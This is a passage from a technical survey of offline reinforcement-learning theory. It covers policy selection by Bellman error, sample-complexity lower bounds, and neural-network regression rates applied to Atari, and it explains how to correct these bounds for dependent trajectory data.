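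As the Bellman error decreased, the lowest return in each group rose and the returns moved closer to the optimum. In the high-error group, the candidate with the lowest error was far from the best. We would expect this from an upper bound on the loss, which rules out bad policies among candidates with low error but allows a candidate with high error to be good or bad.

The worst-case constants don't explain why selection worked here. The state variables are normally distributed, so their density has no positive lower bound and the continuous version of Proposition 4.1 gives no finite bound on the loss. Training used a discount of 0.9, which makes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ ten times smaller than at 0.99, but the reported returns were undiscounted. We can't infer from thirty candidates in one simple problem what Bellman error is low enough elsewhere. But the comparison with the zero function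 is easy to repeat on other logs, because the backup of that function is the expected reward.

### An accurate Q-function or a good policy

How much error is acceptable depends on how the value estimates will be used. They must be accurate to predict how patients will fare under a treatment policy, but to deploy the best policy, they only need to rank the actions correctly in each state.

By Proposition 4.1, with the same $\psi$ and $\gamma$ as before, a root Bellman error of 0.0032 guarantees a root-mean-square value error of at most 10. This tolerance of 0.0032 is over 6,000 times the one that the policy-loss bound gives for a policy loss of 10. Zitovsky and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that Bellman errors are more closely tied to accuracy than to policy performance, and that choosing by Bellman error finds good policies mainly by finding accurate Q-functions. The conclusion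 is plausible, but the size of the gap is weak evidence for it, because the direct argument gives a tolerance of 0.0016 for a policy loss of 10, half the tolerance for the value error.

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* compares $100Q^*$ with a noisy copy of $Q^*$. Multiplying every value by 100 leaves the order of actions unchanged, so the greedy policy for $100Q^*$ is optimal. But its Bellman error at each state-action pair is 99 times the expected reward, so minimizing Bellman error would select the noisy copy even with unlimited data.

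A Q-function can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose, in the example with X and Y, that each of the two actions in the starting state makes up 0.1% of the log and that the candidate's other values are exact. The candidate's root-mean-square value error is then only about 0.3, but its policy still loses 9.9.

Whether a Q-function gives a good policy depends on how large its errors are compared with the gaps in value between actions. If the best action in every state is worth at least 2 more than the next best, the greedy policy is optimal for any Q-function within less than 1 of $Q^*$ everywhere. The Bellman error does not take these gaps into account, so it penalizes an error that changes no decision as much as an equally large one that does.

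### Selection can be as hard as evaluation

In the worst case, choosing the better of two policies is no easier than estimating the return of either, so a different selection method would not avoid these requirements. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, published in its final form at the AAMAS conference in 2026, proves this by turning any reliable selection method into an evaluation method.

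Suppose we want to estimate the return of a policy $\pi$, and we know only that this return is between 0 and 100. We add a new starting state with two actions. One ends the episode with a reward $r$ that we set, and the other enters the original problem. We then use the selection method to choose between taking $r$ and entering the problem to follow $\pi$. We know how the new state works, so we can write its transitions into the log ourselves.

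If the method is accurate to within 1 and chooses $r = 50$, the return of $\pi$ is at most 51. If it chooses $\pi$, the return is at least 49. We then set $r$ to 25 or 75 and repeat the comparison, halving the interval each time. After seven comparisons, the interval is less than 1 wide, and its midpoint is within 1.5 of the true return. The whole procedure fails with probability at most $\delta$ if each comparison is wrong with probability at most $\delta/7$.

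No selection method can therefore need much less data than every evaluation method, and evaluation can need a great deal. One example is a corridor where the only reward is at the end and only one action in each state leads onwards, the one that the behaviour policy takes least often. Even a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly rarely reaches the end. For $A$ actions, $H$ steps and an accuracy of $\epsilon$, the paper derives a lower bound on the order of $A^{H-1}/\epsilon^2$ episodes for selection, up to logarithmic factors. With 4 actions and 20 steps, $A^{H-1}$ is about 275 billion.

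Some selection problems are still easy. If all the candidates have the same return, any choice is correct, even when nobody can estimate that return. The corridor also has extremely poor coverage, which the bounds above exclude by assuming a moderate $C$.

Under such assumptions, selection by Bellman error can be cheaper than evaluation. The log must cover the policies of all candidates and also an optimal policy, and at least one candidate must have a small Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation needs coverage only of the candidates' policies, plus a suitable function class, and does not need a nearly optimal candidate. For episodes of $H$ steps, the guaranteed loss from selecting by Bellman error is

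$$2H\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is the smallest Bellman error among the candidate value functions, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the additional error from estimating it. More data reduces only $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$. The reduction is largest in deterministic environments, where the squared TD error equals the Bellman error. In random environments, its size depends on whether a fairly simple regressor can represent the Bellman errors.

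*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* reports an experiment on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, where these conditions are in doubt. Each game had a million logged transitions, half for training candidates and half for choosing among them. Neither fitted Q-evaluation nor selection by estimated Bellman error consistently beat a random choice. With Breakout candidates from early in training, the Bellman-error method tended to choose networks that had trained only briefly, probably because no candidate was close to optimal and the least trained networks had small values and therefore small Bellman errors.

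### A correct candidate is not enough

The remaining obstacle concerns what the candidates and regressors can represent. Jiang and Xie distinguish two conditions on a class of functions. The class is realizable if it contains the function we are looking for, such as $Q^*$, and Bellman complete if it also contains the backup of every function in it.

In supervised learning, realizability is usually enough, and enlarging the class can only bring it closer to the target. But enlarging a class can break Bellman completeness. The class that contains only $Q^*$ is complete, because $Q^*$ is its own backup, but if we add one wrong function, its backup may not be in the class. Without completeness, fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter linear class that contains the exact value function.

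A list of candidates is a small class of this kind. Jiang and Xie note that even with two candidates, one of them exactly right, the standard methods for learning value functions can't tell which one is right without a second class that contains the backups of both candidates. In BErMin, the regressor's class is this second class. Since the candidates are fixed, enlarging the regressor's class can't remove a backup from it, but the regression then needs more data.

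Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, in general, no method can do without the second class. In their construction, one action in the starting state leads to a known steady reward. The other leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there to a state that gives reward 1 at every step or a state that gives none. The log also contains intermediate states that no policy can reach from the start, and nothing marks them as unreachable. These unreachable states lead either to the state that gives no reward or to a third final state, Z, whose reward never appears in the log.

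There are two versions of this world:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to the reward of 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Value of the steady reward at the start, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Value of the other action at the start, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 24.5 | 49.0 |

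In both worlds, a randomly drawn intermediate state leads to the reward of 1 with probability 1/8, to Z with probability 3/8 and to nothing with probability 1/2. So if each intermediate state appears at most once in the log, the logged transitions look almost the same in both worlds. The two candidates are the exact Q-functions of the two worlds, and choosing the wrong one loses about 12 out of 100.

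The Bellman errors of these candidates differ greatly. In World 1, the candidate from World 2 assigns 49.5 to every intermediate state, but its backup is 24.75 in the reachable states and 74.25 in the others. Half of the logged transitions start in intermediate states, so its MSBE is about 306, while the correct candidate's is 0. But a regressor that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of state predicts the average, 49.5, so the wrong candidate's estimated MSBE is also 0. The regressor's excess risk is about 306, so any valid $b$ would have to be at least that large.

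For any number of states $S \ge 9$ and any $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1, the theorem proves that there is a family of problems with two actions and two candidates, one of them exactly right for every policy. The log's distribution has a coverage constant of at most 16 in these problems. Any algorithm with fewer than $c\,S^{1/3}$ samples has an expected loss of at least $c'/(1-\gamma)$ on some problem in the family, where $c$ and $c'$ are fixed constants.

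Logs that come from actual policies can't contain unreachable states. For such logs, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is at least of the order of the smallest of $S^{1/3}/(\log S)^2$, $2^{C/32}$ and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, for any coverage constant $C \ge 64$. The second quantity is only 4 at $C = 64$, where the theorem rules out almost nothing, and reaches a million at $C \approx 640$. The result is therefore much weaker for ordinary logs with good coverage.

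The obstacle disappears if transitions are deterministic, if the candidates form a Bellman complete class, or if coverage is strong enough that no next state is much more likely after any single state and action than it is in the log. The construction also relies on the reachable states forming an arbitrary subset, with no features that a regressor could use to recognize them. If similar states had similar backups, a regressor trained on some states could predict the backups of others. Any useful excess-risk bound for large state spaces has to assume some regularity of this kind, and the size of the bound depends on how much regularity it assumes.

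## Bounds derived from network size and target smoothness

Most theory about neural-network regression obtains this regularity by assuming that the target is smooth, so that similar inputs have similar values. This gives an a priori bound, which depends only on the sample size, the network's size and the assumed smoothness, so we can write it down before training. The best-known theorems of this kind appeared between 2017 and 2023. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) surveys them together with newer results about networks trained by a specified algorithm. An a priori bound could serve as BErMin's $b$ if its assumptions held and we knew its constants.

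### Approximation error and estimation error

Let $f_0$ be the backup we want to estimate and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions that a network can represent as its weights vary. The network has $D$ parameters in $L$ layers and consists of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose training finds the function $\hat f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest average squared error on $n$ independent transitions. In simplified form, the bound on its expected excess risk is then

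$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f - f_0\|^2 \;\le\; 2\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\|f-f_0\|^2 \;+\; C\,\frac{D L\log D}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the range of the targets and hides further logarithms of $n$. The first term is the approximation error, and the second is the estimation error that Farahmand's procedure for computing $b$ needs for every function class. A larger network reduces the first term and increases the second.

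The estimation term depends on how many functions the network can represent that are distinguishable on $n$ inputs. The usual measure is the pseudo-dimension, the largest number $k$ of inputs at which we can set thresholds so that the network can produce all $2^k$ patterns of values above and below them. For straight lines in one variable it is 2, because lines can produce all four patterns at two points but never all eight at three. For a ReLU network it is at most a constant times $DL\log D$. If $n$ is at least as large as the pseudo-dimension, every function the network can represent is close, on the $n$ inputs, to one in a finite list, and the logarithm of the list's length is roughly the pseudo-dimension times $\log n$. The list adds to the bound a term proportional to this logarithm divided by $n$, just as the bound in BErMin's theorem has a term proportional to $\ln M$ for $M$ candidates.

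We can divide by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ because the loss is squared. The loss of a function $f$ exceeds the loss of $f_0$ by

$$(Y-f)^2-(Y-f_0)^2=(f_0-f)(2Y-f-f_0).$$

If all values lie between $-B$ and $B$, the square of this difference is at most $16B^2(f-f_0)^2$. Its variance is therefore at most $16B^2$ times the excess risk of $f$, so the comparison has little sampling noise when $f$ is close to $f_0$. Without this variance bound, the estimation term would shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$.

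The approximation term depends on the smoothness $\beta$ of the target and the number $d$ of input variables. A function with $\beta = 1$ changes between two inputs by at most a constant times the distance between them. With $\beta = 2$, the same is true of its slope. At a fixed depth, a network with $D$ parameters can in effect divide the unit cube into about $D$ cells and fit each one separately. Each cell has sides of about $D^{-1/d}$, and a function with $\beta = 1$ varies by about that much within a cell, so the squared error is about $D^{-2/d}$. For general $\beta$, the squared error is about $D^{-2\beta/d}$.

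Ignoring depth and logarithms, the two terms are equal when $D^{-2\beta/d} = D/n$. This gives a network of $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ parameters and an excess risk of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

With 10 million transitions, four input variables and $\beta = 1$, for example, the network should have about 46,000 parameters.

### A limit for every method

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no regression method can improve on this exponent for all functions of smoothness $\beta$. The limit can be derived by dividing the cube into $m^d$ equal cells and letting the target have either a small bump of height $m^{-\beta}$ or no bump in each cell. If the inputs are spread evenly, each cell contains about $n/m^d$ observations. With noise of variance 1, their average has a variance of about $m^d/n$. If this variance is larger than the squared height $m^{-2\beta}$, no method can tell from the data which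 cells have bumps, and every method has a squared error of about $m^{-2\beta}$. The variance and the squared height are equal at $m = n^{1/(2\beta+d)}$, where the error is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

If we assume only that the backup is smooth, a better analysis of neural networks therefore can't give a $b$ that shrinks faster. To get one, we would have to assume more about the backup or the inputs.

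### Fewer effective dimensions

In 2020, Johannes Schmidt-Hieber analysed targets that are compositions of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. In *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) trace this idea to a 2017 paper by Kohler and Krzyżak. They explain that the rate depends on the largest number of variables in any of the simpler functions, not on $d$. For instance, the average brightness of a screen depends on every pixel, but we can compute it by adding two numbers at a time, so 2 would replace $d$ in the rate. Deep networks suit such targets because their layers can compute the simpler functions one after another.

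The excess risk can also shrink faster if the inputs fill only a small part of the cube. For example, points on the Earth's surface have three coordinates but lie on a two-dimensional surface. A manifold generalizes this to any number of dimensions. Jiao, Shen, Lin and Huang proved in 2023 that if all inputs lie on a smooth manifold of dimension $d^*$, a ReLU network can achieve an excess risk of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d^*)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The constant factor can still depend on $d$ and on the manifold's volume and curvature.

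This seems to fit video games. Four consecutive screens of Pong mostly show the positions and velocities of a ball and two paddles, which take fewer than ten numbers to describe. But the dimension in the theorem can be much larger if the inputs lie near a manifold and not exactly on it. The 2023 paper then replaces $d^*$ with a quantity of order $d^*\log(d/\delta)/\delta^2$, where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much a projection in the proof distorts distances. For $d^* = 4$, an input of four Atari screens and $\delta = 0.5$, this quantity is about 175 if the omitted constant factor is 1. Jiao and colleagues report that removing the remaining dependence on $d$ in this case is still an open problem.

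An emulator raises the opposite difficulty. It can display only finitely many screens, and a finite set has dimension 0, so the theory, taken literally, gives a rate close to $1/n$, with a constant that depends on the number of possible screens. The nominal dimension is therefore not very informative. The set's structure at the resolution that $n$ observations allow matters more, but nobody has measured it for the Atari logs.

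### What the theorems assume about the network and its training

All of these theorems concern the network with the smallest possible training error. Finding it is a non-convex problem that we can't solve exactly in practice, so researchers have also analysed specific training algorithms.

The survey works through one such proof by Kohler and collaborators. Their network is a weighted sum of many small ReLU networks. The output weights start at zero and the inner weights at random values. After each step of gradient descent, a projection keeps the inner weights within a distance of 1 of their initial values and limits the total size of the output weights. The excess risk is then at most a constant times $(\log n)^5\,n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. With 10 million observations, $d = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor $n^{-1/6}$ is about 0.068, but $(\log n)^5$ is about 1.1 million, so the bound is about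 74,000 times the constant. The number of small networks must also grow faster than $n^{c(\log n+1)}$ for some constant $c$, which is about $10^{120}$ if $c = 1$.

Kohler improved on this in 2026 by showing that a trained network can achieve the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)+\epsilon}$, which has nearly the best possible exponent, with a size and number of training steps that grow only polynomially with $n$. Here $\epsilon$ can be any positive number, but the constant in the bound depends on it. Kohler and colleagues then extended the result to data whose dependence fades exponentially over time and to inputs on a $d^*$-dimensional manifold, with $d^*$ in place of $d$. However, the proof relies on the relevant inner weights staying close to their random starting values, and they note that learning these weights is not important for the results. Gradient descent therefore mainly chooses how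 to combine random features, whereas a network for Atari is supposed to learn its features from the screens. For targets that are compositions of simpler functions, Kohler and colleagues write that nobody knows whether gradient descent achieves the faster rate without an exponentially large network or number of steps.

Other theorems limit the size of the weights rather than their number. For each layer, we add up the absolute weights going into each unit and take the largest sum. The product of these maximums over all layers replaces the parameter count in the estimation term, so the network can be arbitrarily wide. Jiao and colleagues illustrate the difference with networks that solve a differential equation. As they increased the width from 16 to 512, the number of parameters grew 785.5-fold but the median product grew only 3.83-fold, and the median relative error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%.

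| Result | Target and inputs | Network | Training | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard least squares | Smooth target | ReLU, with width set by $n$, $d$ and $\beta$ | Exact minimization | $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ |
| Schmidt-Hieber, 2020 | Composition of functions of few variables | ReLU with most weights zero | Exact minimization | Number of variables per function replaces $d$ |
| Jiao, Shen, Lin and Huang, 2023 | Smooth target, inputs on a manifold | ReLU of prescribed size | Exact minimization | $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d^*)}$ |
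| Limited weights | Smooth target | ReLU of any sufficient width, with a limit on the product of weight sums | Exact minimization | $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d+1)}$ |
| Projected gradient descent | Smooth target | Very many small ReLU networks in parallel | Gradient descent with a prescribed start, step size and projection | $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ |
| Kohler and colleagues, 2026 | Smooth target, inputs on a manifold | Many small networks in parallel, with smooth S-shaped units | Gradient descent from a prescribed start | $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d^*)+\epsilon}$ |

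A practical backup regressor for Atari, by contrast, is a convolutional network. Designers commonly add batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They also stop training early, when the held-out error no longer improves. To save computation, Zitovsky and colleagues suggest using the same architecture and training settings for every candidate.

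The architecture is the smaller problem. After training, batch normalization is a fixed rescaling that we can merge into the weights. A plain ReLU network can reproduce a skip connection, because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Some reinforcement-learning analyses already cover convolutional networks and skip connections.

These bounds are harder to apply when training stops early. If training does not reach the smallest possible training error, the bound on the excess risk needs a third term, equal to twice the gap between the training error reached and that minimum. The large network in the earlier example had a training error of 0.70 and an excess risk of 0.05. If it had enough parameters to fit every noisy target exactly, the smallest possible training error would be 0, and stopping early would add 1.40 to the bound, even though it kept the network from fitting the noise.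 The survey acknowledges that its theorems about trained networks do not cover ordinary dense or convolutional architectures with their usual training.

### The numbers for Atari

Suppose we ignore these differences and apply the rate to the Atari experiments. The training set has $n = 10$ million transitions, which we treat as independent. Each input consists of four screens of $84 \times 84$ pixels, so $d = 28{,}224$. We take $\beta = 1$, set all constants to 1, drop the logarithms and scale all values to lie between 0 and 1.

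| Dimension | Rate at $n = 10^7$ | Transitions needed for 0.01 | Factor of data that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,224 (all pixels) | 0.999 | $10^{28{,}226}$ | $2^{14{,}113}$ |
| 175 (near a 4-dimensional manifold) | 0.83 | $10^{177}$ | $4 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 20 | 0.23 | $10^{22}$ | 2,048 |
| 4 | 0.005 | $10^6$ | 8 |

A regressor that ignores the data and always predicts 0.5 has an excess risk of at most 0.25, and the bound for 20 dimensions is barely better. Only the last row would be useful to BErMin. We can't tell from the log whether the right dimension is 4 or 20, and the bounds for the two differ by a factor of 50.

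The calculation also assumes that we choose the size of the network to suit $n$, $d$ and $\beta$. The standard DQN network for Atari has about 1.7 million parameters in five layers. For a regressor of this size, the estimation term $DL\log D/n$ is

$$\frac{1.7\times 10^6 \times 5 \times 14.3}{10^7} \approx 12,$$

which is twelve times the largest possible excess risk. It would take about 12 billion transitions to bring this term down to 0.01. The problem begins even earlier in the proof, because the bound on the pseudo-dimension is over 100 million, and the counting argument requires at least as many transitions as the pseudo-dimension. For smaller samples, the survey's proof simply uses the fact that the loss is bounded, so the result is vacuous.

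Limiting the weights does not help much here. Each weight commonly starts at a random value between $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to the unit. The absolute weights into a unit then add up to about $\sqrt{k}/2$. For the DQN network, these sums are about 8, 11, 12, 28 and 11 in the five layers, and their product is about 340,000 before training. The survey's complexity bound for networks with this product is about 900 at $n = 10^7$.

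Calculations with all constants set to 1 show how the bound changes with $n$, but not how large it is. The last column of the table, which gives how much more data is needed to halve the bound, is the most reliable because a constant factor cancels. In 20 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data whatever the constant is. The other columns could be too high or too low, and the useful-looking 0.005 is especially sensitive to the constants. It rises to about 0.03 if we restore only the factor for five layers and one logarithm and choose the best network size again, and a constant of 50 would make the bound vacuous.

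Where the theorems do give constants, they are large. According to the survey, for any function with $\beta = 1$ and values between $-B$ and $B$, there is a ReLU network whose largest error is at most

$$19B\sqrt{d}\,(JI)^{-2/d}.$$

The whole numbers $J$ and $I$ control the network's width and depth. In four dimensions, the smallest network that the theorem covers ($J = I = 1$) is 36,936 units wide and 72 layers deep, with more than 95 billion parameters. The theorem guarantees an error of at most $38B$ for this network, while a network that always outputs 0 has an error of at most $B$. The width also contains a factor of $3^d$, so the width required for Atari screens is a number with more than 13,000 digits. These theorems are meant to establish exponents, so there was little reason to look for small constants.

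Even a much tighter bound of this type would add little to BErMin, because it depends on the individual candidate only through the range and assumed smoothness of its backup. If these are the same for all candidates, adding $b$ does not change the choice. If the ranges differ, adding $b$ biases the choice towards candidates whose targets vary little, as described earlier.

### Are Bellman backups smooth?

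The Atari calculation assumed $\beta = 1$, and we can use another value only if the backups really have that smoothness. With $\beta = 10$ in 20 dimensions, the rate at 10 million transitions would be 0.0003 instead of 0.23.

Random transitions can make a backup smoother than the candidate it comes from. Suppose the state is a single number, the next state is the current one plus normally distributed noise, and the candidate's value jumps from 0 to 1 at some point. Averaging over the possible next states makes the backup rise gradually around that point, with a steepest slope of about $0.4/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. More generally, the backup's expected future value changes smoothly with the current state and action if the probabilities of the next states do, however rough the candidate is.

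This effect disappears as the noise gets smaller. With $\sigma = 0.001$ the slope can reach 400, and without noise the jump remains. Atari emulators are close to deterministic. Experimenters often add randomness by repeating the previous action with a probability of 1/4, but this averages only two possible outcomes, which shrinks a jump without smoothing it. Games themselves also have sharp boundaries. For example, a one-pixel difference in a ball's position can determine whether it hits the edge of the paddle or the player loses a life.

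The maximum over actions limits smoothness in a different way, because it can create kinks. For example, the maximum of $x$ and $-x$ is $|x|$, which has a corner at 0 although both functions are smooth. Without enough noise to round off these corners, we can't assume that a backup has a smoothness above 1. The candidates are often ReLU networks, which have many such corners themselves. The maximum does no harm at $\beta = 1$, because the maximum of several functions never changes faster than the fastest-changing of them.

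Even with $\beta = 1$, a smoothness assumption barely restricts the backup if the constant is too large. Suppose two inputs differ only in the position of a ball of $2 \times 2$ pixels in each of the four screens. Up to 32 pixel values then differ, so the distance between the inputs can be about 5.7. A constant of 1 would allow the backup to differ by that much, which is no restriction when all values lie between 0 and 1. The constant does restrict how fast the backup changes between blends of the two inputs, but those blends never appear in the game. Smoothness in pixels is therefore a poor description of what makes game screens similar.

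*On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta et al., 2021) uses a weaker condition that allows jumps. It assumes that backups belong to a Besov space, which can measure smoothness by the average change under a small shift instead of the largest. Shifting a step function on a line by a small distance $t$ changes it by a full step, but only on an interval of length $t$, so the average change is small. The condition fits a game whose value jumps at a few boundaries and varies slowly elsewhere. The required sample size still grows exponentially with $d/\alpha$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\alpha$ is the Besov smoothness.

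### Theorems for deep fitted Q-iteration

Several papers use these regression bounds to analyse fitted Q-iteration with neural networks. The proofs bound the excess risk of the regression in every round and then add up the effects on the final policy. In the version that Jiao and colleagues give, the expected loss after $J$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_j \varepsilon_j + \frac{4\gamma^{J+1}r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

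where $\varepsilon_j$ is the root of the bound on the excess risk in round $j$, $C \ge 1$ measures coverage and rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best possible coverage and rewards of at most 1, the first factor is 19,800. To keep the first term at 10 or less, when no policy can earn more than 100, every regression needs an excess risk of at most $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$.

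Jianqing Fan and co-authors published an early theorem of this kind in 2020. For sparse ReLU networks and smooth backups, they obtained a policy loss of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the square root of the regression rate, plus the error that remains after finitely many rounds. Their proof requires fresh data for each round, because otherwise the targets depend on the same transitions that the regression uses. This takes a lot of data when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes over 1,000 rounds to reduce the second term above to 1, so a log of 10 million transitions would leave fewer than 10,000 for each regression.

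Nguyen-Tang and colleagues allow the algorithm to reuse all of its data. For a policy loss of $\epsilon$, they need a sample size of order

$$H^{4+4d/\alpha}\,\kappa^{1+d/\alpha}\,\epsilon^{-2-2d/\alpha},$$

where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\kappa$ measures how far the log's distribution is from the distributions that matter. With $H = 100$, $\kappa = 1$, $d/\alpha = 4$, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and all constants set to 1, this is $10^{50}$ transitions. If the backups were so smooth that $d/\alpha$ was practically zero, it would still be $10^{10}$. Reusing data also has a price in the exponent, since splitting the data would give $\epsilon^{-2-d/\alpha}$. Which method needs less data according to the theorems depends on the horizon, the dimension and the accuracy we want.

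In 2023, Feng and co-authors limited the network's weights instead of its size and allowed some dependence between transitions within each batch. For 10 million independent transitions per round, $d = 4$, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the best possible coverage, the main term of their bound is about 300,000, or 3,000 times the largest possible return. This calculation again sets the unspecified constant to 1 and leaves out the logarithm.

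BErMin runs one regression per candidate and does not accumulate errors over hundreds of rounds, so its problem is easier than the one in these theorems. It also requires smoothness only for the candidates' backups, not for every function that might arise during training. But it relies on the same regression bound as the theorems' proofs, with the same unknown constants.

These theorems are more useful for understanding and comparing algorithms. They show that an algorithm will find a good policy with enough data, under stated conditions, and which errors grow with a longer horizon or poorer coverage. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger-Föllmer Actor-Critic*, apply this kind of analysis to a method that starts from logged data and continues to learn online. Its policy generates actions by gradually transforming random noise, so it can represent several different good actions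 in the same state. The bound on its average performance separates three sources of error: the value estimates, the network that guides this transformation, and the simulation of the transformation in finitely many steps. Such a bound shows that more simulation steps won't compensate for poor value estimates. They tested the method in practice on six simulated control tasks. Its final scores were higher than those of its own offline starting point on all six and higher than those of Cal-QL, an established competitor, on five.

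## Correcting the bounds for data from trajectories

The Atari calculations above treated 10 million transitions as 10 million independent observations, although each transition starts where the previous one ended. BErMin's theorem corrects for this in the held-out score by dividing the sample size by the forgetting time. But the right correction also depends on what we are averaging, and can be large for the held-out score but negligible for the noise in the backup regression.

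### Measuring dependence

Suppose a patient is either active or inactive and switches between the two with a probability of 5% at each step. In the long run, the patient spends half the time in each state. We estimate the share of active steps from one trajectory of 600 steps. The correlation between states $k$ steps apart is $0.9^k$. Summed over all $k$, these correlations multiply the variance of the estimate by $(1+0.9)/(1-0.9) = 19$, compared with independent observations. The effective sample size is therefore $600/19 \approx 32$.

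Theorems describe this kind of dependence with one of three quantities. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) defines the mixing time as the smallest number of steps after which the distributions from any two starting states are within a chosen $\epsilon$ of each other in total variation distance, the largest gap between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For the patient, this distance is $0.9^k$ after $k$ steps, so with $\epsilon = 1/4$ the mixing time is 14 steps.

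The spectral gap is 1 minus the second-largest absolute eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and a smaller gap means slower mixing. For the patient, the gap is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

The β-mixing coefficient uses the average past instead of the worst starting state. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, define it for a sequence of observations $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ as

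$$\beta(k) = \sup_t\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\| P(Z_{t+k} \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t) - P(Z_{t+k}) \big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

This measures how much knowing the past changes our prediction of the observation $k$ steps ahead. For the patient, $\beta(k) = 0.9^k/2$. A process is β-mixing if $\beta(k)$ goes to zero, and exponentially β-mixing if $\beta(k)$ does so at least as fast as $e^{-ck}$ for some $c > 0$.

### Splitting a trajectory into blocks

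Many proofs for independent data replace one training observation with a fresh one and compare the results. This does not work on a trajectory, because replacing one state changes the states that follow. Blocking avoids this problem. The method goes back to Bernstein in 1927, and Bin Yu developed it for learning theory in 1994.

1. Cut the $n$ transitions into consecutive blocks of length $k$.
2. Keep every other block, so that a gap of $k$ steps separates each block from the next.
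3. Pretend that the remaining blocks are independent of each other. This changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(k)$ per gap.
4. Apply a theorem for independent data to the $n/(2k)$ block averages.
5. Do the same for the blocks left out, and add up the failure probabilities. The dependence contributes at most $(n/k)\,\beta(k)$ to the total.

The training log for the simulated mobile-health trial of Zitovsky and colleagues has 24 episodes of 25 steps, or 600 transitions. If these came from one long trajectory, we could divide them into 60 blocks of length 10 and use 30 at a time. But each episode starts afresh, so we can also treat each one as a block. The table shows how precisely each count lets us estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 with 95% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality.

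| Units treated as independent | What we have to assume | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 transitions | No dependence at all | 0.06 |
| 30 blocks of length 10 | $\beta(10)$ of at most about 0.0008 | 0.25 |
| 24 episodes | Episodes are independent | 0.28 |

Limiting $\beta(10)$ to 0.0008 keeps the added failure probability, $60\,\beta(10)$, below 5%. So blocking gains almost nothing over counting episodes here, and it also requires knowing a mixing coefficient.

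The patient from the earlier example does not meet this requirement. With $\beta(10) \approx 0.17$, the added failure probability would be about 10, which is meaningless because a probability cannot exceed 1. It falls below 5% only for blocks of at least 47 steps, and a trajectory of 600 steps then has only 6 usable blocks. The effective sample size was 32, so blocking reduces it by another factor of about five. Ziemann and colleagues point out that dividing the sample size by the block length is right for the worst case, in which every observation appears $k$ times in the log.

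### Why the noise in a Bellman regression is easier

The noise in the backup regression is the difference between the target and the backup, $W_t = Y_t - \mathcal{B}Q_m(s_t,a_t)$. In a Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend on the past only through $s_t$ and $a_t$. So whatever happened earlier,

$$\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid s_t, a_t \text{ and all earlier transitions}] = 0.$$

A sequence with this property, such as the winnings from each round of a fair game, is called a martingale difference sequence. The states may be strongly correlated, but the noise at one step is uncorrelated with the noise at any other, and this remains true if we multiply each $W_t$ by a fixed function of $s_t$ and $a_t$. The variance of an average of $n$ such terms therefore shrinks like $1/n$, however slowly the process mixes.

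For example, suppose a regressor for the patient has two states to fit and predicts the average of the targets observed in each, and the noise has a variance of 1. In 600 steps, the patient is active about 300 times, with a standard deviation of about 53, so each average uses roughly 300 targets. The excess risk is then about $2/600 \approx 0.003$, nearly the same as with independent data. Replacing the 600 transitions with the 6 usable blocks would give $2/6 \approx 0.33$.

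Like BErMin's theorem, this argument requires that the candidate $Q_m$ not depend on the transitions used for the regression. Here, training the candidates on an earlier part of the same trajectory is enough, because $Q_m$ is then fixed before the later noise occurs.

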